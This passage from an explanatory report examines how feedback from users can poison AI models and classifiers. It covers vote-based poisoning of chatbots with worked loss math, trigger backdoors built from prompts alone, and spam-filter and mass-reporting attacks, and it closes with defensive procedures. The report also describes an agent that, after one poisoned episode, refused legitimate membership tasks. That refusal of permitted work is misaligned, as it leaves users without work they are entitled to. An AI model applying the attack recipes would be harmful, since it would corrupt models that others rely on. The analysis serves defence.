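If all three are true, somebody can affect strangers' conversations after logging off for good, which a jailbreak alone cannot do.

All three premises hold for Meta's experiments and for Cursor, but each can be false elsewhere. The first is false if only vetted staff give feedback. The second is false if the developer uses ratings only to count complaints, though ratings can still do harm if they help decide which version is released. The third is false if each customer gets a separate model. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would confine a poisoned update to one organisation but give each employee a larger share of the training data.

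Training on web pages satisfies the same premises, since strangers write those too, and learning from users adds to that risk. But the amounts of data are very different. Meta says its models generally learn from trillions of tokens, while its heart reward model learned from a million examples. An attacker who votes can also try the updated model and adjust, which is harder to do when the next model trained on the web may be a year away.

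The argument shows only that there is another way into training, not how much anyone can achieve by using it. There are at least three good reasons to think they might not achieve much.

### Honest users may outnumber the attackers

Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million replies a day and honest users rate 0.1% of them, producing 10,000 ratings. If a group submits five ratings from each of 200 accounts that day, it supplies 1,000 of the 11,000 ratings, or about 9%. If all the group's ratings are on a topic that normally draws ten ratings a day, it supplies 1,000 of the 1,010 ratings on that topic, or about 99%.

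The group rated only 0.01% of the day's replies, but its share of the ratings is much larger because almost nobody else rates replies. Better feedback buttons would help a little. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a project with the online marketplace eBay, found that feedback tools in current products were often hard to find and used unclear terms. If a better design raised the honest rating rate to 0.5%, the group's overall share would fall to 2%, but it would still have 95% of the ratings on its chosen topic.

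Implicit signals would make a larger difference. If users rate 0.1% of replies, ten ratings imply about 10,000 replies on the topic. If the developer drew a signal from every reply, the group's 1,000 signals would make up about 9% of the topic's total instead of 99%. To regain a majority, the group would need more than 50 interactions per account per day on one obscure subject, which staff could probably spot. Honest users therefore provide real protection against an attempt to change the model's behavior on all topics at once, but much weaker protection on subjects that few people ask about or rate. Experiments are needed to determine how much a 9% or 99% share would change the model.

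Dilution also assumes that honest users pull the other way, and on refusals, as the hearts at Meta showed, they often don't.

### Users cannot write the responses

At Meta and Cursor, too, an attacker can reward only what the model itself writes. But votes alone can make a behaviour more common if the model already shows it occasionally, as happened with the drift towards "bye". The model sometimes said goodbye, people liked the messages in which it did, and under the highest weight the rate of goodbyes almost quadrupled. As far as anyone knows, no user wanted the chatbot to say goodbye more often.

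Some pipelines also give users more influence over what the answer says. Google's reviewers suggest better responses to the chats they read, and the company trains on their suggestions. A user's misleading prompt or complaint could influence what a reviewer writes, although a careful reviewer would be a good defence. Snowflake's demonstration turns a complaint into a draft rule and also relies on the person who approves the rule to catch misleading complaints.

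### Real users may expose bad behaviour quickly

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model learns from real use. Cheating in a simulation earns the model a higher score, but cheating on real tasks annoys the people who need the work done, so each attempt becomes in effect a bug report. This argument is persuasive for crude damage, such as poisoned feedback that makes Composer write broken code. Programmers would undo its edits within the hour, and Cursor could release a repaired version the same day.

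The argument is less persuasive for the faults that Cursor and Meta found. While Cursor was discarding broken tool calls, users' frustration with them could not reach the training data. Cursor caught the fall in editing through its own monitoring. At Meta, the version that said goodbye too often also earned the most hearts, so it looked like the best of the three in the live test. Staff found the problem by reading its replies.

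Jackson and colleagues also specify that increasing the reward improves the model provided that the reward accurately reflects what users want. When some users are attackers, the reward partly reflects what the attackers want. Honest users can only object to problems they notice. Insecure code often runs without errors, so a programmer who doesn't spot the flaw will keep the edit, and a system that rewards lasting edits will count it as a success.

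## Estimating what one account can change

A group that supplies most of the ratings on a subject is a serious threat only if ratings can teach a model something as specific as a false fact. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested this on a small open model. With 200 poisoned votes among 2,000 training examples, the model preferred an invented claim to a sensible one more than half the time. Getting it to state invented facts in its own words was much harder, though it did learn to write insecure code.

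### Getting the model to write the false answer

The attacker in this study controls only prompts and votes, and wants the model to give a false answer when other people later ask an ordinary question.

The model has to write the false answer before anyone can upvote it. One of the researchers' test claims was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, which no model was likely to write unprompted because they had made the animal up. The attacker therefore gives the model two statements, one false and one harmless, and asks it to pick one at random. The attacker upvotes the response if the model picks the false statement and can downvote it if the model picks the harmless one. In a stronger variant, the attacker also includes a question that ordinary users might ask, which helps link the vote to that question.

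The attack works only if what the model learns carries over to conversations that don't contain the attacker's instructions. The model might instead learn only to favour one option when a user asks for a random choice, which would harm nobody else.

Hilel and colleagues used a script to assemble the prompts, responses and votes in their training examples, instead of collecting them from a live chatbot. They measured separately whether a model would produce such responses on request. An attacker using a real product might meet refusals or added warnings, which would waste some attempts.

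### Why uncertain answers are the easiest to change

Most of the experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a form of preference tuning that learns from single votes. For each vote, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = 1 − σ(*f* × β × (*r* − *z*))

- *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- *r* compares the model with its original version. It is the logarithm of the chance that the model now writes this response to this prompt, divided by the chance that the original would have written it. It starts at 0 and rises as the response becomes more likely.
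- *z* is the average of *r* over all the responses the model might now give to the prompt. This average, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have drifted overall.
- β is a number the developer chooses to balance following the votes against staying close to the original model. Hilel and colleagues used 0.1.
- σ(*u*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

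After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as *r* rises above *z*, so training makes the response more likely. After a thumbs-down, the loss rises with *r* instead, so training makes the response less likely.

Suppose the model can give only two answers to a prompt, a false one with probability *p* and a true one with probability 1 − *p*. Let *s* be the gap between the model's internal scores for them, so that *p* = σ(*s*). At the start of training *r* and *z* are both 0, and the slope of σ there is 1/4. An upvote on the false answer then pushes *s* up by an amount proportional to (β/4)(1 − *p*), and a downvote on the true answer pushes it up by (β/4)*p*. The attacker sees the false answer with probability *p* and the true one with probability 1 − *p*, so the average push per prompt is:

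*p* × (β/4)(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × (β/4)*p* = (β/2)*p*(1 − *p*)

Votes change the model most when *p*, the probability that it repeats the false claim, is 50%. At 1% or 99%, their effect is only about 4% as large. If an attacker simply ordered the model to repeat the claim, they would get plenty of responses to upvote, but the votes would barely change the model, so the attacker asks for a random choice instead.

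Hilel and colleagues also tested DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt:

loss = −log σ(β × (*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)))

Here *r* has the same meaning as before and is calculated for each response in the pair. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A pair is useful to the attacker only if it contains one false and one true answer. Two independent answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is again largest when *p* is 50%. DPO suits products that show two answers side by side, since a single thumbs-up doesn't provide a pair.

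### Results when the model chose between two statements

Hilel and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with about 7 billion weights. In the experiments on invented animals, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data that stood in for honest users' votes. Hilel and colleagues then gave the trained model pairs of statements, one poisoned and one sensible, and counted how often it assigned the poisoned statement the higher probability.

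| Target | How the attacker taught it | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Votes on random choices | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal | Votes on random choices, with the ordinary question added | 5% | 65% |
| Invented animal | Writing the training examples directly | 5% | 97% |
| False financial news | Votes on random choices | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Votes on random choices, 2,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned | 0–3% | 53% |

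With the ordinary question added, the attacker who could only vote gained about two-thirds as much as one who could write the training data. Being unable to write responses therefore limits an attacker, but operators should not rely on that limit for protection.

The false news included a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index and an emergency rise in US interest rates. Without poison, this small model scored 34%, so it was often wrong about such subjects anyway. The insecure code switched off a check that confirms a program is connected to the genuine website, in this case a cryptocurrency exchange. Without the check, a criminal could intercept the traffic.

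### Results when the model answered in its own words

Checking whether a model is more likely to write a false statement than a sensible one is a weak test of belief. A model that would write the false statement in one answer out of 10,000 and the sensible one in one out of 20,000 would count as poisoned on that question, although users would almost never see the false claim.

Hilel and colleagues therefore also asked open questions and had GPT-4o check the answers for signs of the poison. The invented facts mostly did not appear. They reached 16% of answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, compared with the 200 poisoned examples behind the 65% result. But the insecure code appeared in 60% of open-ended answers.

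One likely reason for the difference is that the model could already write the insecure line, so the votes only had to make it more common, whereas nothing in its earlier training described a wag. If so, votes are more dangerous when they push a model towards something it can already do, such as writing careless code or recommending a particular brand, than when they are used to teach it something new. However, two facts and one coding flaw are too few to establish this.

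The higher figures call for caution for two other reasons. For the open-ended tests, the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a fifth and go through the data three times, because their usual KTO settings could make the model collapse. The settings behind the 65% result may therefore produce a model that no developer would release. The published file list also shows that some invented claims appeared in both training and testing, so part of the preference for them may reflect familiar wording.

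The effects under DPO were small, at 11% and 5%. According to the conference abstract by Hilel and colleagues, the effects persist under both DPO and KTO, so the vulnerability doesn't depend on a particular loss. That may be right, but the evidence is much stronger for KTO.

Nobody has shown that the attack works on a commercial product. Hilel and colleagues trained the model directly on votes, whereas Meta trained a reward model on hearts and then combined its scores with rewards for helpfulness and safety. A false claim would have to survive both steps, and nobody knows how much of it would. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already filter out such votes, and say they contacted major providers to help them reduce the risk. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the attack so far, but *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models,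 includes "feedback poisoning" through the rating option.

### Poisoning with prompts alone

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who supplies prompts but never votes. The attacked model learns from a reward model's scores, not directly from users' votes.

The attacker looks for prompts that lead to toxic responses that the reward model mistakenly rates highly. Training then reinforces the toxicity even though no person approved of it. Each prompt contains a common word, such as a politician's name, as a trigger. The attacker wants the finished model to be toxic when the word appears and to behave normally otherwise, so ordinary tests won't reveal the problem.

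Chen and colleagues tried two ways of finding such prompts. They selected existing sentences that had the right effect, and they constructed prompts that made a model repeat a toxic sentence from the prompt. They developed both kinds on GPT-2, an older public model, with a substitute reward model, so the attacker needed no inside knowledge of the target.

When constructed prompts made up 1% of the training data (40 of 4,000 prompts), Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model had an average toxicity score of 0.254 with the trigger and 0.078 without it. An automatic classifier assigned the scores, which run from 0 to 1. The score with the trigger was more than three times the score without it, although Chen and colleagues' abstract describes toxicity as up to two times higher. Selected sentences had a much smaller effect, with scores of 0.138 with the trigger and 0.109 without it.

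The results are erratic, though. The score with the trigger was 0.254 when the constructed prompts made up 1% of the data, 0.179 at 5%, and 0.217 at 50%. On the smallest model tested, with one of the two prompt collections, the selected sentences left toxicity at 0.173, lower than the 0.222 after training on clean data. On a larger model, even random sentences containing the trigger raised the score from 0.056 to 0.130. Since the attack was weaker with fifty times as much poison, much of the measured effect may be noise.

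The test was also favourable to the attacker. Chen and colleagues measured toxicity in responses to 700 toxic Wikipedia comments, and ordinary questions would probably produce less toxic responses. Their reward models were fairly simple classifiers of hate speech, toxic comments or sentiment. They say the attack depends on how well the reward model detects toxic behaviour, and a developer today would probably use a better one.

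The mechanism is still worth taking seriously because limiting votes per account would not stop it. To estimate what one account can change, an operator has to count the prompts that account contributes as well as its votes.

### How much work "a single user" would have to do

Hilel and colleagues describe their attacker as a single user, who needs 200 poisoned votes in the main experiment. The model picks the false statement about half the time, so collecting 200 upvotes takes roughly 400 prompts, or 200 prompts if the attacker also downvotes the harmless answers. At one prompt a minute, that takes three to seven hours. One determined person could do it, although anyone looking for hundreds of similar requests for a random choice would easily notice them.

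All 200 votes also have to reach the training data. If the developer trains on one rated conversation in ten, the attacker needs about 2,000 votes. A cap on what each account can contribute might then force them to use Sybil accounts.

It is harder to estimate how the attack scales, because that depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned votes or a fixed share of the data. In the experiment, 200 votes were 10% of the data. Suppose a service collects 10,000 honest ratings a day and trains on a month's worth, or 300,000. If the attacker needs the same number of votes, 200 are still enough, and one person can cast them. If the attacker needs the same share, they must cast about 33,000, which would take an organised group or automation.

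Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 to 10 attackers could supply 1% of the prompts. They assume 4,000 to 20,000 prompts in total and about 38 from each user, the average for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. These are small datasets by current standards. In a round of a million prompts, the size of the dataset behind Meta's heart reward model, 1% would be 10,000 prompts, about as many as 270 average users would contribute.

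### Whether the number or the share matters

Hilel and colleagues tested this with their false financial news. They combined between 0 and 1,000 poisoned examples with between 0 and 10,000 ordinary ones, and trained 240 models for each combination. According to the first version of their paper, 1,000 poisoned examples raised the rate at which the model chose false news from about 27% to 85% with 2,000 ordinary examples, and from 32% to 73% with 10,000. Diluting the poisoned examples with five times as much ordinary data cut their share from 33% to 9%, but the increase in false choices fell only from 58 percentage points to 41.

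The revised version gives a score of 73% with only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1%. The first version appears to give the same score for 1,000 poisoned examples. The difference matters a good deal for estimating the risk, so the figure of 100 needs confirmation.

The number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data because developers train in batches, and each step moves the weights by the average push from the examples in one batch. Hilel and colleagues used batches of 33. At that batch size, if the developer uses each example once, a poisoned example contributes a thirty-third of one step, whether the round has 2,000 examples or 200,000. More honest examples add steps, but they don't cancel the poisoned push unless they push the other way. The share matters more if the developer uses larger batches as the data grows. With ten times as much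 data in batches ten times as large, each poisoned example has a tenth of the influence. This is approximate because real training software also rescales the steps.

The honest data in these experiments did little to counteract the poisoned votes, because it covered unrelated subjects and Zephyr had trained on it before the experiments began. A real service might also receive votes from honest users who ask about the S&P 500 and dislike the false answer. The experiments do not show how many such votes would cancel 200 poisoned ones, so they are most informative about subjects on which hardly any honest users vote.

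*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents written by the attacker could plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data. A rare trigger phrase favours the attacker because honest users never type it, so they never supply examples that counteract the poisoned ones.

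*PoisonBench* (2024), which tested 21 models, reports a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share of preference data and the attack's effect. This needn't conflict with the other findings. When researchers change the share but keep the dataset the same size, they also change the number of poisoned examples, so they can't tell which caused the effect. The paper also found that larger models are not inherently more resistant, so an operator can't assume that results on 7-billion-weight models overstate the danger for bigger ones.

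Adding clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 poisoned examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one that went out of use long ago. Models trained on these examples alone took on a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to unrelated questions from Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples, in which other users got current bird names, raised that rate to 72% in one model and 77% in another. The rate stayed low for users with other names.

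The proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so training on these examples alone does not teach a model to connect the odd behaviour with the name in particular. Clean examples of the same task provide the contrast by showing the task without the name or the odd behaviour. Unrelated data does not have this effect by itself, and the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100 instead of 600, the rate in one of the models was only about 8%.

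Honest users of a busy chatbot would supply plenty of contrasting examples, since they ask about the same things without the trigger. But Clarke and colleagues chose the training responses themselves rather than using votes. Hilel and colleagues' attack has no trigger, so there is no particular reason to expect clean data to strengthen it. Chen and colleagues' attack has a trigger and was strongest on Llama 2 at the lowest share they tried. That is consistent with clean data strengthening the attack, but noise would explain it equally well. A developer who trains a test model only on suspicious examples and sees nothing wrong therefore can't conclude that the examples are harmless.

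An account that casts 20 votes a day contributes 600 a month if the developer keeps them all. In a service that trains on 300,000 ratings a month, that is 0.2% of the data. Hilel and colleagues' main experiment is a useful comparison, because the account would supply three times as many poisoned votes but a fiftieth of the share. They did not test that many poisoned votes in so large a dataset. Until somebody does, it is safer for operators to plan around the number of votes than the share, particularly for subjects that attract few honest votes.

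### When one example is enough

The figures above apply to systems that learn by adjusting weights. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that builds its own security policy from experience. Without poisoning, the agent completed all 50 legitimate tasks involving memberships and invitations, but after one poisoned episode it completed only 18. It refused at least one legitimate request in each of the ten poisoned runs, but it still completed every unrelated task and blocked the malicious instructions that the policy was meant to stop.

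The agent appears to keep its policy in memory, so this probably doesn't poison the model's weights. But it explains why one bad example can do so much damage. A mistaken rule can affect every request it covers as soon as the agent adopts it, whereas a vote only slightly changes the chance of an answer, and other votes can outweigh it.

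## Using spam reports and moderation flags as labels

Spam filters have learned from users' mail since the early 2000s, and attackers have poisoned them on real services as well as in the laboratory. Unlike a vote on a chatbot's answer, a spam report or moderation flag labels something that another person wrote, for example as "spam" or "abusive". An attacker can therefore write the content and let honest people label it, or put false labels on other people's content. Catching dishonest reporters stops only the false labelling, because the first attack uses honest reports.

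### Honest labels on the attacker's emails

SpamBayes is a filter that sorts email into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied an attack on an organisation that trains a single SpamBayes filter on everyone's mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly. The attacker can send emails but cannot choose their labels. Every attack email enters the training data correctly labelled as spam, and *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later book chapter on the same attack, notes that an ordinary user would probably give it the same label. But the attacker fills these emails with words from normal correspondence, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail.

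The filter first gives each word *w* a raw score:

P(*w*) = N_H × N_S(*w*) / (N_H × N_S(*w*) + N_S × N_H(*w*))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and N_S(*w*) and N_H(*w*) are the numbers that contain *w*. A word that appears in only two emails is weak evidence, so the filter pulls its score towards a starting value *x*:

f(*w*) = (*s* × *x* + N(*w*) × P(*w*)) / (*s* + N(*w*))

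N(*w*) is the number of training emails containing the word, and *s* sets the strength of the pull. The example uses 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, with *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, and an attacker who sends 100 emails that each contain all three words below. The figures are invented, but the scores are calculated from the formulas.

| Word | In legitimate emails | In spam before the attack | Score before | Score after |
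|---|---|---|---|---|
| "budget" | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| A known supplier's name | 10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| A new supplier's name | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The attack hardly affects the common word, but it makes both names strong evidence of spam. Rare subjects are the easiest to poison, as with the insults that a few pupils taught SimSimi.

To judge a whole email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the rest:

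I = (1 + H − S) / 2, where H = 1 − χ²(−2 × Σ ln f(*w*))

S is the same as H but with 1 − f(*w*) in place of f(*w*), and χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are words. The score is close to 1 when most of the words look like spam. SpamBayes treats an email as legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as unsure in between. In the example, the score of an email containing two words as common as "budget" and three known suppliers' names would rise from about 0.01 to 0.82, changing the verdict from legitimate to unsure. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure verdict nearly as bad as a spam verdict, since the user has to search another folder or sort the mail by hand.

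The researchers put whole dictionaries into the attack emails. With 10,000 training emails, 101 attack emails containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings found in real mail.

The attack emails made up only 1% of the messages, but they were very long. When the attacker sent twice as many, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training data, or about 86% of all the words. An operator who measures the poisoned share should therefore check whether the system counts messages or words. Limiting how many words one email contributes would probably have weakened this attack considerably.

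A targeted version needs far fewer words. A company could try to block a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that names the rival, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 legitimate emails, using a filter trained on 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. (They describe 300 emails as 16% of the training data, but it is 6%.) Partial guesses work because the spam scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

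The victim may never notice, because people seldom look for an email they didn't know was coming. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) applies the idea to elections, where an attacker poisons voters' spam filters to silently suppress messages from an online voting system.

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. The better one, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each email before training on it. The operator trains a small filter twice, on 20 emails with and without the suspect one, compares the mistakes on 50 others, and repeats this with five different samples. In a preliminary trial, this caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not distinguish the targeted emails from ordinary spam, because they affect only the filtering of a future message that is not among the 50. A chatbot developer would have the same difficulty with votes on a subject that the tests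 don't cover, and training a language model twice for every vote would cost far too much.

The other defence resets the filter's cut-off points after each round of training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of nearly all emails, spam included, so new cut-offs might still separate spam from legitimate mail. With this defence, legitimate mail never went into the spam folder, but users gained little because almost all spam was marked "unsure", even when the attack emails were only 1% of the total.

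### False labels on real spam

Spammers can also submit false labels. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports at least four large campaigns against Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Some of the most advanced spam groups reported masses of spam as "not spam", hoping to teach the filter to let similar messages through. The campaigns suggest that attackers think the method is worthwhile, but they are weaker evidence that it works, because Bursztein gives no figures for how much extra spam got through.

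The SpamBayes formula shows roughly how false "not spam" reports could weaken a filter. If 200 training emails contain a spammer's brand name and all of them are labelled "spam", the name scores close to 1. If the spammer's accounts get half of those emails relabelled as legitimate, the score falls to about 0.5 and the filter ignores the name. Gmail is harder to manipulate because it combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations.

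*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found that spammers were using real users' hacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the computers sending it continue for longer. The paper's method, which looks for clusters of accounts, identified 1.1 million as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that rate applies to all honest accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would wrongly suspect 170,000.

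"Not spam" reports are one of the few ways to find out that a filter has blocked something important, so ignoring them would be a poor defence against poisoning. According to an old Microsoft post, *A bit more on the spam chief interview*, the company's hosted mail service sent a copy of each email reported as "not spam" to staff for analysis, because the writer thought that people judged these mistakes more accurately. A spammer then has to fool a person as well as a program, but human review becomes expensive when spammers report millions of messages.

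### Reports against legitimate people and businesses

In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app, hoping to hurt its standing in Apple's and Google's app stores. Bursztein describes this as one of the most egregious cases he saw that year. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. The CNN campaign used ratings instead of abuse reports, but it shows how feedback can fail to measure what an operator wants to know. A store would have been wrong to treat those ratings as complaints about crashes or missing features.

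Moderation flags can be misread in the same way. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, argue that a flag shows only that somebody objected. Vine, a short-video service, had a single report button with no way to give a reason. Longer menus of reasons helped, but users still had no way to report that a video was disturbing but worth keeping. YouTube kept heavily flagged footage of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during protests in 2009, because it considered the footage newsworthy.

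The absence of a flag is even harder to interpret, because users who don't flag a post may approve of it, dislike it but think it should stay, or doubt that reporting would help. Whether a post was flagged is therefore a poor label for whether it breaks the rules. Training on flags can also build in a prejudice without any organised attack. Facebook once removed a picture of two men kissing, from the soap opera *EastEnders*, after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. Facebook later restored the picture and apologised, but a classifier trained on those flags would have learned the users' mistake.

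Groups have also coordinated their flagging. From 2007 until at least 2011, the bloggers behind "Operation Smackdown" told supporters which YouTube videos to report as promoting terrorism. In 2013 Twitter introduced a button for reporting individual tweets, after a British campaigner received many rape threats. Crawford and Gillespie write that within weeks, white supremacists were using the button to shut down feminists' accounts.

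Meta defines mass reporting as a coordinated effort to abuse its reporting systems and get accounts or content "incorrectly taken down". In late 2021 it announced the removal of a network in Vietnam that had mass-reported activists and other critics of the government. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) reports that the network filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against its targets. The network relied mainly on people's real accounts and duplicates of them, so a system that looked only for invented people could have missed much of it. *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (JURIST, 2023) describes a network in Bolivia, linked to the government, that combined fake accounts with mass reporting of opposition figures.

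Documented cases suggest that mass reporting continues, although it is not among the five subjects of Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The best-documented cases are from Serbia. According to MFRR's *Serbia* (2026), a statement from a European press-freedom network, Instagram suspended two photojournalists' accounts after dozens of fake profiles filed false reports about them. In other attacks that month, somebody flooded news outlets' accounts with fake followers, apparently to make the outlets look fraudulent.

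SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* gathers testimony from twenty users and traces the attacks to November 2025. It cautions that nobody has conclusively established how the follower attacks work. Instagram suspended one organisation that had no surge in followers, and one outlet kept its account despite a surge. The attacks usually began on Friday evenings, probably to delay a response. Most of the users eventually reached a human reviewer, and Instagram then promptly restored their accounts.

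Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes an account that threatened to have an archive page taken down unless the archivists deleted certain posts. Within two days, somebody had filed copyright claims against about seven posts. Meta removed the posts and then suspended the page. The people named as complainants told the archivists they had filed nothing. An operator who judged the claims by the named complainants' records would have used the records of people who hadn't filed them.

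The evidence from Ethiopia is weaker. In March 2026 the outlet Inform Africa alleged that organised reporting had caused a wave of suspensions and removals on TikTok. In a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published in *Ethiopia*, TikTok replied that the article offered only anecdotes and that the company acts on violations of its rules, however many reports it receives. Many creators had their accounts suspended, but a suspension alone doesn't show that reports caused it.

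### How a removal can create a training label

These campaigns aimed to get posts or accounts removed immediately, and there is no public evidence that any of them changed a model. A wrongful removal affects one post or account, and the platform can undo it by restoring the content. When a false report becomes a training label, the label has no effect until the next update, but the new model may then misjudge every similar post, including posts whose authors may not know that anyone filed a false report.

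Removals can also serve as labels. Suppose a site hides any post that receives 20 reports and trains its abuse classifier on past removals. In one week, 20 accounts report 300 posts containing a protest slogan, and the site hides them, while another 100 posts with the slogan stay up. The training data then labels 75% of posts with the slogan as abusive. The updated classifier may start hiding such posts without any reports, and the site adds those removals to the data for the next round. The problem would then continue even if the attackers stopped after the first week.

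The security company Kaspersky tested a similar loop, without user reports, on its own email filter. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes DeepQuarantine, a model that examines only some of an email's technical headers and decides whether to delay the message for further checks. Its training labels are the verdicts of Kaspersky's wider anti-spam system. An attacker can send obvious spam with headers copied from a rival company's emails. The wider system correctly blocks the spam because of its text, and DeepQuarantine then learns that the rival's headers indicate spam.

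The researchers simulated this by adding such headers, already labelled "spam", to the training data. Once more than 5% of the data was poisoned, the model became strongly inclined to quarantine the rival's real emails. With 100 million training emails, an attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which monitoring would probably detect. But when the poisoned headers also contained a timestamp matching the new model's release date, poisoning 0.1% of the data, or about 100,000 emails, was enough to shift how the model classified that day's mail.

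Ordinary accuracy measures barely changed in either experiment. The test data contained the same proportion of falsely labelled emails as the training data, so learning the false label improved the model's score. A golden set therefore needs labels that don't come from the system under test.

Chatbot developers need to know where each label came from. If a developer's own classifier flags a conversation for safety review and the flag becomes a label without anyone checking it, the classifier is trained to repeat its own mistakes.

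### From a report to a usable label

Bursztein advises against any direct loop from feedback to punishment, and the same caution makes sense for training. A workable procedure might look like this:

1. Store the report, who sent it and what it concerns. The number of reports can decide what staff look at first, but should not trigger a penalty or create a label.
2. Group reports about the same item and have a person judge the item. If there are too many items, review a random sample, plus some from every account that receives unusually many reports.
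3. Record whether the reviewer agreed with each reporter.
4. Tell the affected person what happened and let them appeal to somebody who didn't make the first decision.
5. Train on the reviewer's decision, and correct the stored label if an appeal succeeds.

Grouping reports about the same post makes mass reporting much less effective, because a thousand complaints then require only one decision and produce only one label. It helps less against users who together report many different posts.

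Random sampling works well for estimating the overall share of reports that are false. If a service receives 10,000 reports in a week and 20% are false, the estimate from a random sample of 500 will usually fall between about 16% and 24%. But a campaign of 50 false reports against a small charity would contribute only two or three reports to that sample, and reviewers might not notice anything unusual. The additional checks on heavily reported accounts are meant to catch such campaigns. Staff should also review some posts that nobody reported, since otherwise the model learns only from reported posts.

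A reporter's record helps decide how much their next report should count, but attackers can build a good record by reporting obvious spam for a few months, or in effect buy one. Meta's 2026 report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that the company thinks somebody was ageing for later use.

How the operator measures reporters' accuracy also matters. The online game League of Legends had a "Tribunal" in which players judged reported behaviour and earned points for voting with the majority. Players who kept voting against the majority could lose their vote. Under such a rule, a large enough group of attackers would be rated as accurate. Comparing reports with trained reviewers' decisions avoids this, as long as the reviewers are right. Neither measure would help against the attack on SpamBayes, because the people labelling the emails labelled them all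 correctly.

Judging by the Serbian attacks, platforms need to handle appeals at weekends too. They also need to correct the stored label when an appeal succeeds. Otherwise, a platform can restore an account on Monday and still train on Friday's mistaken suspension.

### What European law requires

EU law requires some of this procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets users notify platforms about content they consider illegal. According to the MFRR statement's summary of Articles 16 and 17, a platform that restricts someone's content or account must tell them without undue delay and give specific reasons. *All DSA Articles* summarises Article 20 as requiring an internal appeals system and Article 21 as providing for independent bodies to settle disputes when an appeal fails. Small platforms are exempt from most of the platform-specific duties.

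Under Article 22, a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator can award "trusted flagger" status to applicants with particular expertise. Platforms must then give priority to their notices within that expertise, as Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. The platform must still verify that the content is illegal rather than remove it automatically, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). An operator who converted these notices directly into training labels would skip that verification.

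There were more than 70 trusted flaggers by May 2026. The draft guidelines would have them publish annual reports, and the guidelines would also explain how they can lose their status, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*. The Commission planned to adopt a final version in the second half of 2026.

Article 23 requires a platform to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, and then to stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. It also requires a case-by-case assessment, according to the copy of the article in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The threat of suspension should deter a person who files hundreds of false notices under one name. It is much less useful against a thousand people who file one each,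 because none of them does so frequently, or against someone who uses other people's names. The operator must still decide whether to keep a suspended person's earlier reports in the training data.

### The cost to honest groups

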